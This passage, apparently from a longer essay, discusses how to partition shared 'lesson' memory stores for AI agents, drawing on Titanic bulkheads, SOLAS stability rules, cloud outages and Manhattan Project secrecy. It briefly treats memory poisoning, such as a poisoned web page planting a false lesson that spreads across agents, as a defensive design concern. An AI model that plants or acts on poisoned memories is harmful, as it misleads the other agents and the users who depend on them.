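- The model that distils lessons. Caura provides default models for tenants that don't choose their own, and a model classifies each new memory and scores its importance. If the model that writes lessons tends to mistake one company's habit for a general rule, it will do so in every partition it serves.
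- The prompt for that model. If it strips out the details that show where a lesson applies, it does so for every tenant at once. Anthropic's separate stores for users, teams or projects can likewise share a single agent configuration.
- The retrieval code. MemClaw's fetching fault was in code that all fleets used, so it opened every fleet's memories together. The repair closed them together too.
- The administrator. OpenAI lets the owner of a workspace control whether memory is available to everyone in it, and an owner in Claude Tag can edit or delete any channel's memories. In MemClaw, the tenant key could fetch all eight secrets, including the four that agents had written for themselves alone. Anyone who steals such a key, or makes a mistake with it, isn't limited by the boundaries inside the tenant.

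A bad update to the model, prompt or code also reaches every partition, much as shared updates have brought down isolated software cells together.

These common parts put a ceiling on containment. Suppose a store has k equal partitions, and a share s of bad lessons comes from something they all use. If the boundaries work perfectly against the rest, then

containment = (1 − s) × (1 − 1/k)

With 20 partitions and no shared cause, containment is 95%. If a fifth of bad lessons come from a shared cause, containment drops to 76%, and a thousand partitions can't raise it above 80%. Nobody seems to have measured this share, s, for a working service. An operator could estimate it by looking for the same false lesson in partitions whose agents had no common source for it. If the same mistakes keep appearing, using a second distilling model or a different prompt for some partitions would probably help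 more than adding partitions.

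## Ships: the Titanic's bulkheads and the rules for subdividing hulls

Ship designers have to decide where to put internal walls without knowing where the hull will be damaged. They have much better evidence than anyone has for lesson stores, because courts investigate sinkings in detail and regulators keep statistics on collisions. Programmers have borrowed the term "bulkhead" for a software pattern that isolates parts of a service.

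A watertight bulkhead is a steel wall across the hull that runs from the bottom of the ship up to one of the decks. A ship floats when the water it displaces weighs as much as the ship does. If one compartment floods, that length of hull stops holding the ship up, and the ship settles until the rest of the hull displaces enough extra water to make up for it. The bulkheads at either end of the compartment contain the flooding only while their tops stay above the water. The decks over them usually have stairs and hatches, so water that reaches the top of a bulkhead pours over it into the next compartment.

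### Five flooded compartments

The Titanic had 15 bulkheads, which divided the hull into 16 compartments. Edward Wilding, a naval architect at the ship's builder, Harland & Wolff, told the British inquiry in 1912 that the designers had calculated where the waterline would be with each pair of adjoining compartments flooded (*Testimony of Edward Wilding*). In the worst case, the tops of the bulkheads would be about two and a half feet above the water.

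That was the design standard, but the ship could take somewhat more. The table gives the conclusions from the *Observations* of the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry and from Wilding's calculations.

| Flooded compartments | Result |
|---|---|
| Any two adjoining | Floats, with all bulkhead tops above water |
| Any three of the front four | Floats, with all bulkhead tops above water |
| The front four | Floats, though water covers the tops of some forward bulkheads |
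| The front five | Sinks |

The iceberg opened six of the Titanic's compartments. From the bow, they were the forepeak (a small compartment at the front), three cargo holds, and boiler rooms 6 and 5. Within ten minutes, water in the first five stood about 14 feet above the keel, far more than the pumps could handle. Water entered boiler room 5 only about as fast as it flows from a fire hose. Flooding in the five forward compartments was enough to sink the ship, and the inquiry concluded that the leak in boiler room 5 made no real difference.

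Water in the front of the ship pulled the bow down. According to the inquiry's *Gradual Effect of the Damage*, the water probably reached the top of the bulkhead behind boiler room 6 about an hour after the collision. It then ran over into boiler room 5 and filled it, which pulled the bow lower and put the next bulkhead under water. The ship sank two hours and forty minutes after it hit the ice. Wilding testified that the bulkheads were strong enough to hold back water up to their full height, so the main failure was that water went over them.

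Wilding estimated that about 16,000 tons of water came in during the first 40 minutes, and calculated from this that the openings totaled only about 12 square feet, roughly the area of a narrow door. But they were spread along the side of the ship. The inquiry put the length of the damage at about 300 feet, although by its own list of compartments the farthest leak it was sure of was just under 250 feet from the bow. The forward compartments were about 50 feet long, so damage of that length was bound to cross several of them.

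Wilding was sure that the Titanic would have survived hitting the iceberg head-on, though the collision would have been much more violent. The bow would have crumpled for 80 or perhaps 100 feet, killing the firemen who lived there. The first two compartments together were 91 feet long, so the damage might just have reached a third, and the ship could float with three of the front four flooded. Another liner, the Arizona, had driven straight into an iceberg decades earlier and reached port.

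The Titanic also had more bulkheads than any rule required. Wilding testified that the Board of Trade's written regulations required four. The rules of Lloyd's, the ship classification society, covered ships only up to 680 feet long, but would have required about 13 if extended to the Titanic's length.

One taller bulkhead might have helped the Titanic more than several extra ones. The bulkhead behind boiler room 5 ended at E deck. In *Effect of Additional Subdivision on Flotation*, the inquiry concluded that the ship would have stayed afloat if that bulkhead had reached C deck, about 20 feet higher, and only the six compartments certainly damaged had flooded. Wilding believed that boiler room 4, the next one back, was also leaking, although the inquiry thought the evidence very doubtful. If he was right and the pumps could not keep up, the extra height would not have helped. Chirnside's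 *Would Higher Watertight Bulkheads Have Saved Titanic?* quotes Wilding's later testimony that the ship would still have sunk if the bulkheads had reached the top of the funnels.

### Adding up the damage cases

After the disaster, governments agreed on the first version of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). For many years, its rules for passenger ships mostly required a ship to survive with a set number of compartments flooded. Designers now calculate a probability of survival instead. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, explains the method in its *Revised Explanatory Notes to the SOLAS Chapter II-1 Subdivision and Damage Stability Regulations*.

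The designer starts by dividing the ship's length into zones, usually at the bulkheads. Each zone is a possible damage case, and so is each group of two, three or more adjacent zones. For every case, the designer calculates two numbers. The first, p, is the probability that a collision floods exactly those zones, based on records of past collisions. The second, s, is the probability that the ship then neither sinks nor capsizes. The attained index, A, is the sum over all cases:

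A = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

The ship complies if A is at least R, the required index, which can depend on the ship's size and the number of people aboard. A ship floats deeper when full than when nearly empty, so the designer calculates the index for three loading conditions. The two deeper conditions count for 40% of A each, and the lightest for 20%.

A made-up ship with a single bulkhead shows how this works. It has two compartments and therefore three damage cases.

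| Damage case | p | s | p × s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward compartment only | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Rear compartment only | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Both compartments | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| **Attained index A** | | | **0.79** |

The third case is a collision at or near the bulkhead, which opens the hull on both sides of it. A designer who left this case out would calculate that the ship survives about 96% of the time (0.77 out of 0.80), when the real figure is 79%.

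Suppose the required index is 0.85, which is 0.06 more than the ship's. Making the rear compartment completely safe on its own would add only 0.03. But if the designer changes the ship to survive the flooding of both compartments 40% of the time instead of 10%, the last row rises from 0.02 to 0.08 and the ship just passes. This calculation shows the designer where the losses are, which a count of bulkheads can't do.

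The usefulness of such an index depends on which cases it includes. It covers collisions, while separate rules deal with ramming and grounding, and it gives no weight to damage beyond a maximum length. Because the index is an average, a ship could score well overall and still have one short stretch of hull where even a small hole would sink it. The regulators therefore added a rule that passenger ships must survive minor damage wherever it occurs. They also treat the index as a way of comparing ships rather than as an exact probability of survival, because the accident records are too limited for that.

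### What subdivision costs a ship

Every bulkhead adds steel, which reduces the weight of cargo a ship can carry, and divides space that the owner might prefer to keep open. People also have to pass through bulkheads, and all but three of the Titanic's had doors. Engineers and firemen used the doors at the bottom of the ship, and most of the doors higher up connected parts of the passenger accommodation. When the commissioner asked about sealing a spiral staircase through which water had risen, Wilding replied that the firemen needed it to reach their quarters.

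Doors depend on someone closing them. The officer on the bridge shut the Titanic's engine and boiler room doors almost immediately, but two doors higher up, on F deck, stayed open for at least part of the sinking. The crew later reopened many of the lower doors, probably to bring a suction pipe forward to the pumps. None of this affected the outcome much, because each lower door had a float that would close it if water came in, and Wilding thought that closing the doors between F and E decks would have kept the ship afloat five or ten minutes longer. In boiler room 5, a closed coal bunker held back the leak for about an hour, until the water burst its door, which was weaker than the walls.

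Modern designers must count much smaller openings. Under the SOLAS notes, if floodwater could spread through an opening, the designer calculates survival both with and without that spread and uses the lower result. For a ship up to 150 metres long, the designer can treat leakage through pipes as minor only if the pipes between two compartments have a total cross-section of at most 710 square millimetres, about the area of a single pipe 3 centimetres across.

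A bulkhead that runs lengthwise can make a ship less safe because it keeps water on the damaged side, so the ship leans that way. The lean lowers the tops of the crosswise bulkheads on that side, and water can then get over them. If enough of one side floods, the ship rolls over. Wilding told the inquiry that Harland & Wolff had fitted lengthwise bulkheads in two earlier liners, the Teutonic and the Majestic, and that they were later removed or had holes cut in them because of this danger. He also thought that the Mauretania, a rival liner with coal bunkers along its sides, would probably have rolled over if 300 feet of bunkers amidships had flooded on one side.

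The inquiry nevertheless concluded that lengthwise bulkheads would have kept the Titanic afloat. The ship would have leaned, but the crew could have corrected this by letting water into tanks on the other side. Some ships now have ducts that do this without crew action. The SOLAS notes treat the levelling as instantaneous if it takes no more than 60 seconds, and do not count any that happens after ten minutes.

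### Boundaries for the damage that is likely

The Titanic's designers planned for damage at one point, but the iceberg damaged the hull along its side. Both kinds of damage occur in lesson stores. A poisoned web page or one agent's wrong conclusion usually enters at a single point, and a boundary can keep it within one partition. A bad prompt for the model that distills lessons affects every partition, however finely the store is divided.

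An operator could therefore log where each past bad lesson came from and which agents it reached, then check which boundary would have stopped it. If most of a company's bad lessons come from one public website, separating the agents that browse that site from those that don't may contain more harm than separating coding agents from invoicing agents, even though the second split looks more natural.

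The earlier containment estimates for task partitions assume that a bad lesson enters only one partition. But about 17% of the workplace tasks that Belikova and colleagues collected need more than one skill, and a lesson from such a task could enter more than one partition. If the same share of bad lessons enter two of four equal partitions, average containment falls from 75% to about 71%.

This is a modest loss, because two contaminated partitions do roughly twice the harm of one. The loss is much more serious where one partition is supposed to catch the other's mistakes, as when one model family reviews another's work. That case is much closer to the made-up ship, where nearly all the danger came from flooding both compartments. An operator who relies on such checks should estimate the risk of both partitions being contaminated directly, instead of assessing each one separately.

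The taller bulkhead also has a rough equivalent in stricter checks on the store that every agent can read. A false lesson in that store bypasses every partition at once, so these checks may help more than adding several partitions.

The rule about minor damage also carries over to lesson stores. A store with good average containment may still have a partition where a single bad lesson would be disastrous, such as the one for agents that can move money. The operator can set a minimum level of containment for that partition, whatever the average is.

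The problem with lengthwise bulkheads partly carries over to lesson stores. A poisoned lesson may spread further in a small partition, where fewer lessons compete with it, so a boundary that protects the agents outside may leave those inside worse off.

### Water and lessons

The comparison with ships partly fails because most lessons are useful, while seawater does no good in any compartment. A perfect bulkhead lets no water through, but a boundary that blocks all lessons keeps useful ones from agents every day, even if no bad one ever arrives. The SOLAS index has no term for this loss. An operator who only maximised a similar index for a lesson store would give every agent its own partition and lose the gains that ShareMem's users got from each other's experience.

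Useful lessons are more like the engineers and firemen who walked through the bulkhead doors than like water. A ship can let crew through on ordinary days and close the doors in an emergency because a simple float can detect water. A false lesson looks much like a true one, so an operator has no equally simple way to know when to close a boundary.

A ship also sinks as a whole. The Titanic could float with four of its sixteen compartments flooded but not with five, so keeping water out of one more compartment can save the entire ship. If five of a lesson store's sixteen partitions contain a false lesson, the agents using the other eleven can usually carry on. Each boundary therefore prevents roughly the harm that the lesson would do on the other side, and an operator has less reason than a shipbuilder to add many of them. The exceptions are when a single mistake can bring down the whole service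 or when the partitions depend on each other's work.

The last difference is that copying a text leaves the original in place, whereas water that flows into one compartment has left another. Water also takes time to come through a hole. The inquiry thought that the Titanic would probably have floated somewhat longer with its doors open, because some of the water would have run towards the stern and kept the bow up. Spreading a bad lesson over more partitions doesn't help in this way, because every copy is as strong as the first. Deleting one copy doesn't weaken the others either, whereas pumping out some of the water helps a ship.

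The size of a leak also matters less in a lesson store than in a ship. The Titanic's pumps could have handled the leak in boiler room 5 if it had been the only one, but a single stored sentence can mislead every agent that retrieves it.

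## Software: isolated cells and the updates that brought them down together

Many customers of an online service share the same servers, so one customer's bad request or one faulty update can stop the service for everyone. In the bulkhead pattern, engineers split a service into parts that can fail separately, but copied data has still made those parts fail together.

### Complete copies behind a thin router

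AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* describes a thorough version of isolation, in which engineers run several complete copies of the service, called cells. Each cell has its own servers and data and handles some of the customers. A router uses something in each request, such as the customer's number, to send it to that customer's cell. A separate control plane creates cells and moves customers between them. A service with 30 servers can group those same 30 into cells, although each cell needs some spare capacity of its own.

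If a service has N cells of equal size, a fault that stays inside one cell affects 1/N of customers. With ten cells, 90% of requests go through as usual.

Cells help more with some faults than with others. Suppose each cell has a 1% chance of losing power in a given month. With one cell, there is a 1% chance that all customers lose service. With ten, a power failure somewhere is about ten times as likely, but each failure affects a tenth of the customers, so the average loss is still 1%. Cells do reduce the average loss from a request that crashes any server it reaches. In an undivided service, the customer's software keeps retrying the request, and each retry can bring down another server until none are left. Dividing the service into N cells confines the crashes to one cell and cuts the average loss to 1/N of what it would otherwise be. A false lesson is more like the crashing request,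 because one agent writes it once and the boundary determines how many others can read it.

All customers still depend on the router. AWS's *REL10-BP03 Use bulkhead architectures* therefore advises keeping it as simple as possible. It also advises against letting cells share data or grow without limit, and against updating them all at once.

Moving work out of a failed part of a system can spread the failure. On 20 October 2026, one of the three zones in Google's London region lost power. According to Google Cloud (2026), work redirected from that zone overloaded the other two, and some regional services stalled because they still depended on components in the failed zone. A lesson store could have a similar weakness if it searched other partitions whenever an agent's own partition had nothing relevant. The agents receiving outside lessons would then be those with the fewest lessons of their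 own to check them against.

### Shuffle sharding

AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* explains how Amazon got more isolation from the same number of servers. In its example of eight servers, ordinary partitioning makes four fixed pairs and gives each customer one pair. If a customer's requests crash both servers in a pair, a quarter of all customers lose service.

With shuffle sharding, customers can have any two of the eight servers. The number of possible pairs is

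(8 × 7) ÷ 2 = 28

Suppose a customer on servers 1 and 4 sends requests that crash both. Of the 28 pairs, one contains both servers, 12 contain exactly one, and 15 contain neither. If customers are spread evenly over the pairs, only 1/28 of them (3.6%) lose both servers. Another 43% lose one, but their software can detect the failure and try the other.

The numbers improve quickly with more servers. Amazon's Route 53, which translates web addresses into numeric ones, has 2,048 virtual servers and assigns four to each customer's domain. There are about 730 billion possible sets of four, and Amazon ensures that no two domains share more than two servers.

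This doesn't carry over to lessons, because it relies on customers' software being able to tell when a server has failed. A crashed server returns an error or nothing, so the software tries the next one. A false lesson gives no such sign, so an agent may act on it, and a good lesson from a second store doesn't cancel it.

Shuffling could make contamination worse. Suppose there are eight small lesson stores, and each tenant reads and writes two of them. If one tenant's agent writes a false lesson to both of its stores, every tenant that reads either store can retrieve it. Of the 28 possible pairs, 13 include at least one of those stores, so the lesson can reach 46% of tenants, compared with 25% if the stores were divided into four fixed pairs.

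An operator could restore the 1/28 figure by having agents act on a lesson only when both of their stores contain it. But useful lessons would also be held back until agents on other pairs discovered them.

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google Cloud runs its services in separate regions around the world. In each region, a program called Service Control checks whether a request is authorised and within the customer's quota, using that region's own database. The regions therefore worked much like cells, except that Google copied policy data to all their databases almost instantly because quotas apply worldwide.

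Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report. On 29 May, Google began adding a new quota check to Service Control, one region at a time. The check contained faulty code that would run only after a certain kind of policy change. Nobody made such a change during the release, so every region passed without running that code.

At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the database and reached every region within seconds. The new code tried to read the missing values and crashed. Each time Service Control restarted, it read the same data and crashed again.

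Google's engineers began investigating within two minutes and found the cause within ten. They had built a switch to turn off that part of the program and finished applying it everywhere about 40 minutes after the outage started. The smaller regions recovered first. In the large us-central1 region, so many copies of the program restarted together that they overloaded the database, and full recovery took up to 2 hours 40 minutes. Google's first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also taken down its status page.

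Google froze changes to Service Control and promised several repairs. If a check fails, the program should let requests through instead of blocking them. New code should start switched off so that engineers can turn it on gradually. Google also promised to spread globally copied data in steps, with enough time between them to find problems, even where the business wants the data everywhere at once.

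### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. One of its filters uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a visitor is a bot. The model needs a file listing the features it uses, and Cloudflare generated a new one every five minutes and sent it to its whole network.

Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions. The program that built the file queried the database for a list of columns without specifying which database they should come from. After the change, the results also included duplicates of those columns from an underlying database. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the software that read it had a limit of 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software crashed.

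| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers begin the permissions change |
| 11:28 | Customers' visitors see the first errors |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers route two affected services around the fault |
| 13:37 | They focus on restoring an older file |
| 14:24 | They stop new files from going out |
| 14:30 | A good file reaches the network, and most traffic recovers |
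| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

Cloudflare was making the permissions change gradually, which at first made the fault harder to diagnose. A file was bad only if the query ran on an updated part of the database, so the network failed, recovered and failed again as good and bad files went out. This looked like an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which ran on separate systems, also went down by coincidence.

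Customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software got no errors. Their version gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked suspected bots turned away real people. This failure resembles a false lesson more than a crash does, because the system kept running and gave wrong answers. A monitor that checked only for crashes would have missed it.

Cloudflare already released software in stages, but not configuration files. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that a configuration change reached 90% of the company's servers within seconds. On 5 December, before Cloudflare had fixed this, another instant change broke 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes.

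In spring 2026, Cloudflare finished a programme of repairs. Most internal configuration changes now go out gradually, and a system called Snapstone reverses them if monitoring detects a problem. If a server can't read a new file, it keeps using the old one. Cloudflare estimates that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before Snapstone detected it.

Google and Cloudflare had both treated code as risky and data as routine. Operators of lesson stores could easily do the same, because a lesson is just a sentence in a database. They may test a new model for weeks before using it, while a lesson that changes what every agent does can appear in search results within a second of being written. Cloudflare had to update its bot filter quickly to keep up with attackers, but few lessons are that urgent.

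### A clean-up job in February 2026

A smaller outage shows how much a change's slow spread can help, even when it is accidental. Some Cloudflare customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, which Cloudflare announces to the internet so that traffic can find them. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new job meant to delete blocks that customers no longer wanted. The job requested blocks marked for deletion but left a value empty, and the server returned every block.

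The job began deleting at 17:56 UTC. An engineer found it and stopped it at 18:46, after it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks. Each deletion took effect across the whole network immediately, but the job worked through the list one item at a time and at that pace would have needed more than three hours to withdraw every block. Engineers restored the last blocks at 23:03.

The job was part of Cloudflare's safety programme and was meant to replace a risky manual step. Cloudflare now plans a circuit breaker that would halt changes when they happen too fast or too broadly.

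The nightly jobs that tidy a lesson store carry a similar risk, since a faulty one could empty every partition. An operator could limit how many lessons a job may change in an hour and have it stop for a person's approval when it reaches the limit.

### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, engineers release a change to a small group first and check a health measure such as the error rate. If the measure stays within a set limit for long enough, the change goes to a larger group. If it doesn't, the system automatically restores the previous version. Cloudflare's software releases start with its own employees, then go to free customers, and then to growing shares of paying ones.

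A slow rollout helped Amazon in February 2026. According to Amazon's status page, quoted in Outage Roundup (2026), a bad update took about 12 hours to go out, so it had reached only some customers when staff noticed the wider problem.

For a lesson store, the first group could be agents whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to see. A coding agent with a good test suite finds out within minutes that a lesson was wrong, while an agent that pays invoices may not.

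The boundaries between stages can also fail. On 30 September 2026, a temporary hold on updates to Microsoft's network gateways expired, and many of them updated within a short time. The restarts overloaded the systems that managed the gateways, and customers in 33 regions had problems. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), some gateways also reported being healthy before they had reloaded their settings. The update then moved to their backups too early, and some customers lost both the gateway and its backup. A lesson store that holds new lessons for review could have the same trouble if it released a backlog of approved lessons all at once.

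### Faults that appear late

Health checks catch only faults that appear while the checks are running. Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service that directs web traffic to customers' applications, already released configuration changes in stages when it failed on 29 October 2025. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) explain in *Azure Front Door* that the servers loaded a bad configuration normally and crashed only later, when they cleared the old one from memory. The change passed every check as it spread worldwide, and the system then saved it as the "last known good" version, which an automatic rollback would restore.

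Microsoft initially slowed these releases from 5 or 10 minutes to about 45. It also made the fault appear sooner by having servers fully load a configuration before they report success. Such faults should now appear within ten seconds at each stage. Each server also has a separate process, which Microsoft calls the Food Taster, that loads every new configuration first and handles no customer traffic. In a drill in January 2026, engineers gave it a faulty configuration, and the update stopped within about five seconds. By March, Tiwari and colleagues had cut the release time to about 20 minutes.

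Lessons have no equivalent of a crash on loading, so an operator usually has to wait for agents to use them. A simple calculation gives the length of the wait. Suppose agents across the whole service would use a lesson u times a day, and a share f of them are in the first stage. The operator needs the results of n uses to tell a bad lesson from a good one, and each result takes d days to arrive. Then

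stage length = d + n ÷ (f × u)

To choose n, suppose agents normally fail 10% of the tasks where the lesson applies, and a bad lesson raises that to 35%. The operator could withdraw the lesson if at least 5 of the first 20 uses fail. This rule would catch the bad lesson about 88% of the time and wrongly remove a harmless one about 4% of the time.

The table shows the stage length for a lesson that agents use 40 times a day, and how many times they would use it before all 20 results were in.

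| Agents in first stage | Length, immediate results | Uses | Length, results after 30 days | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 days | 20 | 40 days | 80 |
| 25% | 2 days | 20 | 32 days | 320 |
| 100% | half a day | 20 | 30.5 days | 1,220 |

When results are immediate, catching a bad lesson takes as many uses with a small first stage as without one, but those uses stay within a smaller group. A small first stage prevents most of the damage when results take a month, as they might for payments that accountants check at month-end. The operator could prevent more by suspending the lesson after 20 uses and waiting for the results.

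Rarely used lessons are a problem under any of these arrangements. A lesson used once a week across the whole service would take 20 weeks to reach 20 uses even if every agent had it, and almost eight years in a 5% stage. The operator would have to test such a lesson on saved tasks or have a person check it.

### When no stage is long enough

Some faults appear only under particular conditions, and waiting doesn't expose them unless those conditions occur. On 12 November 2026, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft 365 services failed for many customers, and the disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. The fault came from a change that Microsoft had started releasing in July and that had run worldwide for more than three months without causing trouble.

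Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that coincided that day. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the affected servers, and North American use was at its peak. The servers could normally have handled all three, but the hidden defect made them stop responding under the load. *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026) reports that more than 80% of the servers in a key gateway were unresponsive at the worst point. Microsoft's lab tests had missed the defect because they used a different mix of traffic and less powerful machines.

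The hospital analyst's stored query for "last year" could behave similarly. On 1 January, the past twelve months and the previous calendar year are the same period, so a trial in early January would find almost no errors. By July, the two periods overlap by only half. An operator who tested the query for three weeks in winter would approve it, and its answers would get worse all spring. Extending the trial to four weeks would hardly help, but running the query once with a date in July would reveal the problem.

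### Undoing a release

Rolling back a lesson is harder than rolling back a configuration file. Once Cloudflare's servers had the old file and had restarted, they worked as before. If an operator deletes a lesson that misled agents for a month, the wrong payments and reports remain, and so do any new lessons that agents drew from that work.

Restoring an old copy of the whole store would remove those later lessons, but also every good lesson written since. The copy also has to predate the harmful lesson. Azure Front Door's saved version was bad because the system made it before the fault appeared, and a nightly backup of a lesson store would likewise include any lesson whose harm takes weeks to show. An operator who learns the results of payments after 30 days needs backups that go back more than 30 days.

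Microsoft's crash in October 2025 led servers to discard their saved configurations for all customers, and rebuilding them during the recovery took about four and a half hours. Servers now discard only the customer configuration that fails a check. With good provenance records, the operator of a lesson store can likewise remove only the bad lesson and whatever agents derived from it.

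## State secrecy: what need-to-know cost at Oak Ridge and before 11 September 2001

Governments partitioned information long before software companies did, mostly to prevent disclosure rather than contamination. Their usual rule is need-to-know, under which people receive only the information their jobs require. Somebody has to decide in advance what each job requires and can get it wrong.

### Need-to-know in the Manhattan Project

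The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes two rules for classified information in the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. People could have information only if they needed it to do their jobs, and only as much of it as the job required. Employees worked in small teams and could not discuss or inspect other teams' work. The Army split up factory blueprints so that few people could tell what a whole plant was for, and divided orders for raw materials among several suppliers for the same reason.

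General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted each man to know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". His main reason was security. The project hired so many people so quickly that its officers expected some spies to get in, and a spy who knew one small part of the work could give away only that part. Groves also thought the rule made people more efficient, because it kept them working on their own tasks instead of satisfying their curiosity.

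Information leaked despite the secrecy. The atomic bomb project's official history records more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014). Most of the leaks that security officers traced came from carelessness or ignorance, and about a hundred cases involved espionage.

Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, was an exception to the need-to-know rule. Hawkins, Truslow and Smith (1961), in *Manhattan District History*, explain that many of its scientists had seen subdivision slow other war research and strongly opposed it. The Army let them talk freely inside the laboratory and in return isolated it from everyone else, with fences, travel limits and eventually censored mail. Any staff member with scientific training could attend a weekly colloquium on the laboratory's problems.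 Los Alamos was like one wide partition with a strict outer boundary.

Los Alamos had the most valuable secrets, so Soviet spies would have concentrated on it whatever its internal rules were. That they got their most useful material there is therefore weak evidence for Groves's position.

The outer boundary also made planning harder. In the summer of 1943, Los Alamos received such vague and contradictory estimates of when the factories would deliver bomb material that its governing board thought sensible scheduling was impossible. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, did not get permission to visit the factories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, until November.

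### Green water at Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge separated uranium-235, which can sustain the fast chain reaction in a bomb, from the much more common uranium-238. In a chain reaction, each atom that splits releases neutrons, which split other atoms. If the lump of uranium is too small, too many neutrons escape and the reaction stops.

The physicist Richard Feynman recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that Oak Ridge kept making mistakes in measuring the uranium-235 in its samples. His colleague Emilio Segrè wanted to go there and watch. The Army at first refused because it wanted to keep all of Los Alamos's information in one place, but Segrè insisted.

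At the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large container of green uranium nitrate solution. He asked whether they would handle it the same way once it was purified. They said they would, and he asked whether it might explode. Nobody there had thought of that. According to Feynman, the Army first responded that the visit had been a mistake because now the workers were upset.

The officers had ruled out the danger because they knew that a bomb needed something like 20 kilograms of purified uranium, and the plant would never hold that much. They didn't know that water slows neutrons down and that slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily. Feynman put the amount needed in water at less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the amount needed without it. The modern American safety standard, ANSI/ANS-8.1, sets limits of about 0.8 kilograms for uranium-235 in nitrate solution and about 20 kilograms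 for solid metal, a ratio that falls between Feynman's two fractions.

Oppenheimer asked Segrè to find every place in the Oak Ridge plant where uranium could collect, while two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much could safely come together. Feynman then took the results to Oak Ridge and found the problem was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed large lots of boxes in one room, but not the boxes against the other side of the wall, in the next room. Neutrons can pass through a wall, so amounts of uranium that were safe separately could be unsafe that close together.

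The simple remedies were to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and to space the boxes farther apart. The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give these instructions without explaining how neutrons work. Feynman answered that people couldn't follow the instructions without understanding them, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless he explained. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. Oak Ridge then set up its own groups to do the calculations, and its engineers began to redesign the plant.

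### How well the story holds up

Feynman told this story to entertain, in a talk about thirty years later. The official history supports its setting. Hawkins and colleagues report that Los Alamos needed to discuss methods for analysing uranium, among other things, with Oak Ridge, and that the two sites got permission to exchange information only after a struggle. Their account of these exchanges does not mention the storage hazard, so the details come mainly from Feynman.

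Most of the danger was still to come when he visited. He says Oak Ridge was producing only tiny amounts of uranium-235 and practising its chemistry on ordinary uranium. According to *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (2021), pure material first arrived at Los Alamos in amounts above 100 grams in late 1944. The workers were learning habits that would have become dangerous as production grew.

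Feynman also says that the plant would have blown up. Uranium in water is more likely to release a burst of deadly radiation than to explode like a bomb, because the liquid heats, bubbles and spreads out. Such a burst exposed eight workers at Oak Ridge in June 1958, after enriched uranium solution leaked into a drum during cleaning. All eight survived the immediate effects. Staff at the plant understood the hazard by then, so explaining a danger doesn't always prevent an accident.

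Secrecy meant to prevent disclosure had also contaminated the plants with false information. The National Counterintelligence Center reports that officials gave workers at the electromagnetic plant in Oak Ridge a plausible but misleading account of the process and its product. A worker who reasoned carefully from that account could have reached the wrong conclusion about what was safe.

Feynman's second example comes from Los Alamos itself. The Army had assigned young technicians to run calculating machines there without telling them what the numbers meant, and they finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the work, they finished nine in three months, nine times the rate. Feynman credits the explanation, but he had also just replaced a manager who had been neglecting the group, and the technicians began running two or three problems at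 once. Still, they invented some of the faster methods themselves, which would have been hard without knowing what the numbers were for.

### Szilard's eighteen months

The physicist Leo Szilard made the largest claim about the harm done by compartments. He told a congressional committee after the war that compartments had kept scientists from realising that enough uranium-235 could be produced for bombs. Without the compartments, he said, the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier, which would have been around the start of 1944.

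Groves replied that compartments had sped up the work by keeping people to their tasks. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, adds a reason to doubt that faster science would have meant a much earlier bomb. The scientists' work was only one of many critical parts of the project. Factories had to be designed, built and run for months before there was any material for a bomb.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because Szilard's complaint was about the decision to produce uranium-235, which had to come before the factories. But the project had made that decision by the time Groves took over in September 1942. If compartments delayed it, they were probably the ones that civilian research committees had imposed from 1940. Szilard's claim is therefore poor evidence against Groves's version of the rule.

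Both men also had reasons for their views. According to Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, a senior colleague had warned Groves that Szilard wanted scientists to run the project. *Leo Szilard*, from the US Energy Department's information office (OSTI), reports that Groves kept Szilard under investigation even after security officers recommended stopping. The eighteen months remain a guess by a well-informed critic, because nobody can rerun the war without compartments. James Franck, another physicist on the project, took a middle position in September 1945, saying that the Army had needed to be strict but that this had wasted talent and lost time.

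### Before 11 September 2001

*The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004), the official American inquiry into the attacks, describes facts that one agency or office had and another needed. In January 2000, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) learned that Khalid al Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, had an American visa. In March it learned that his companion Nawaf al Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. It did not put them on the watchlist that border officials used or tell the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). Both men helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

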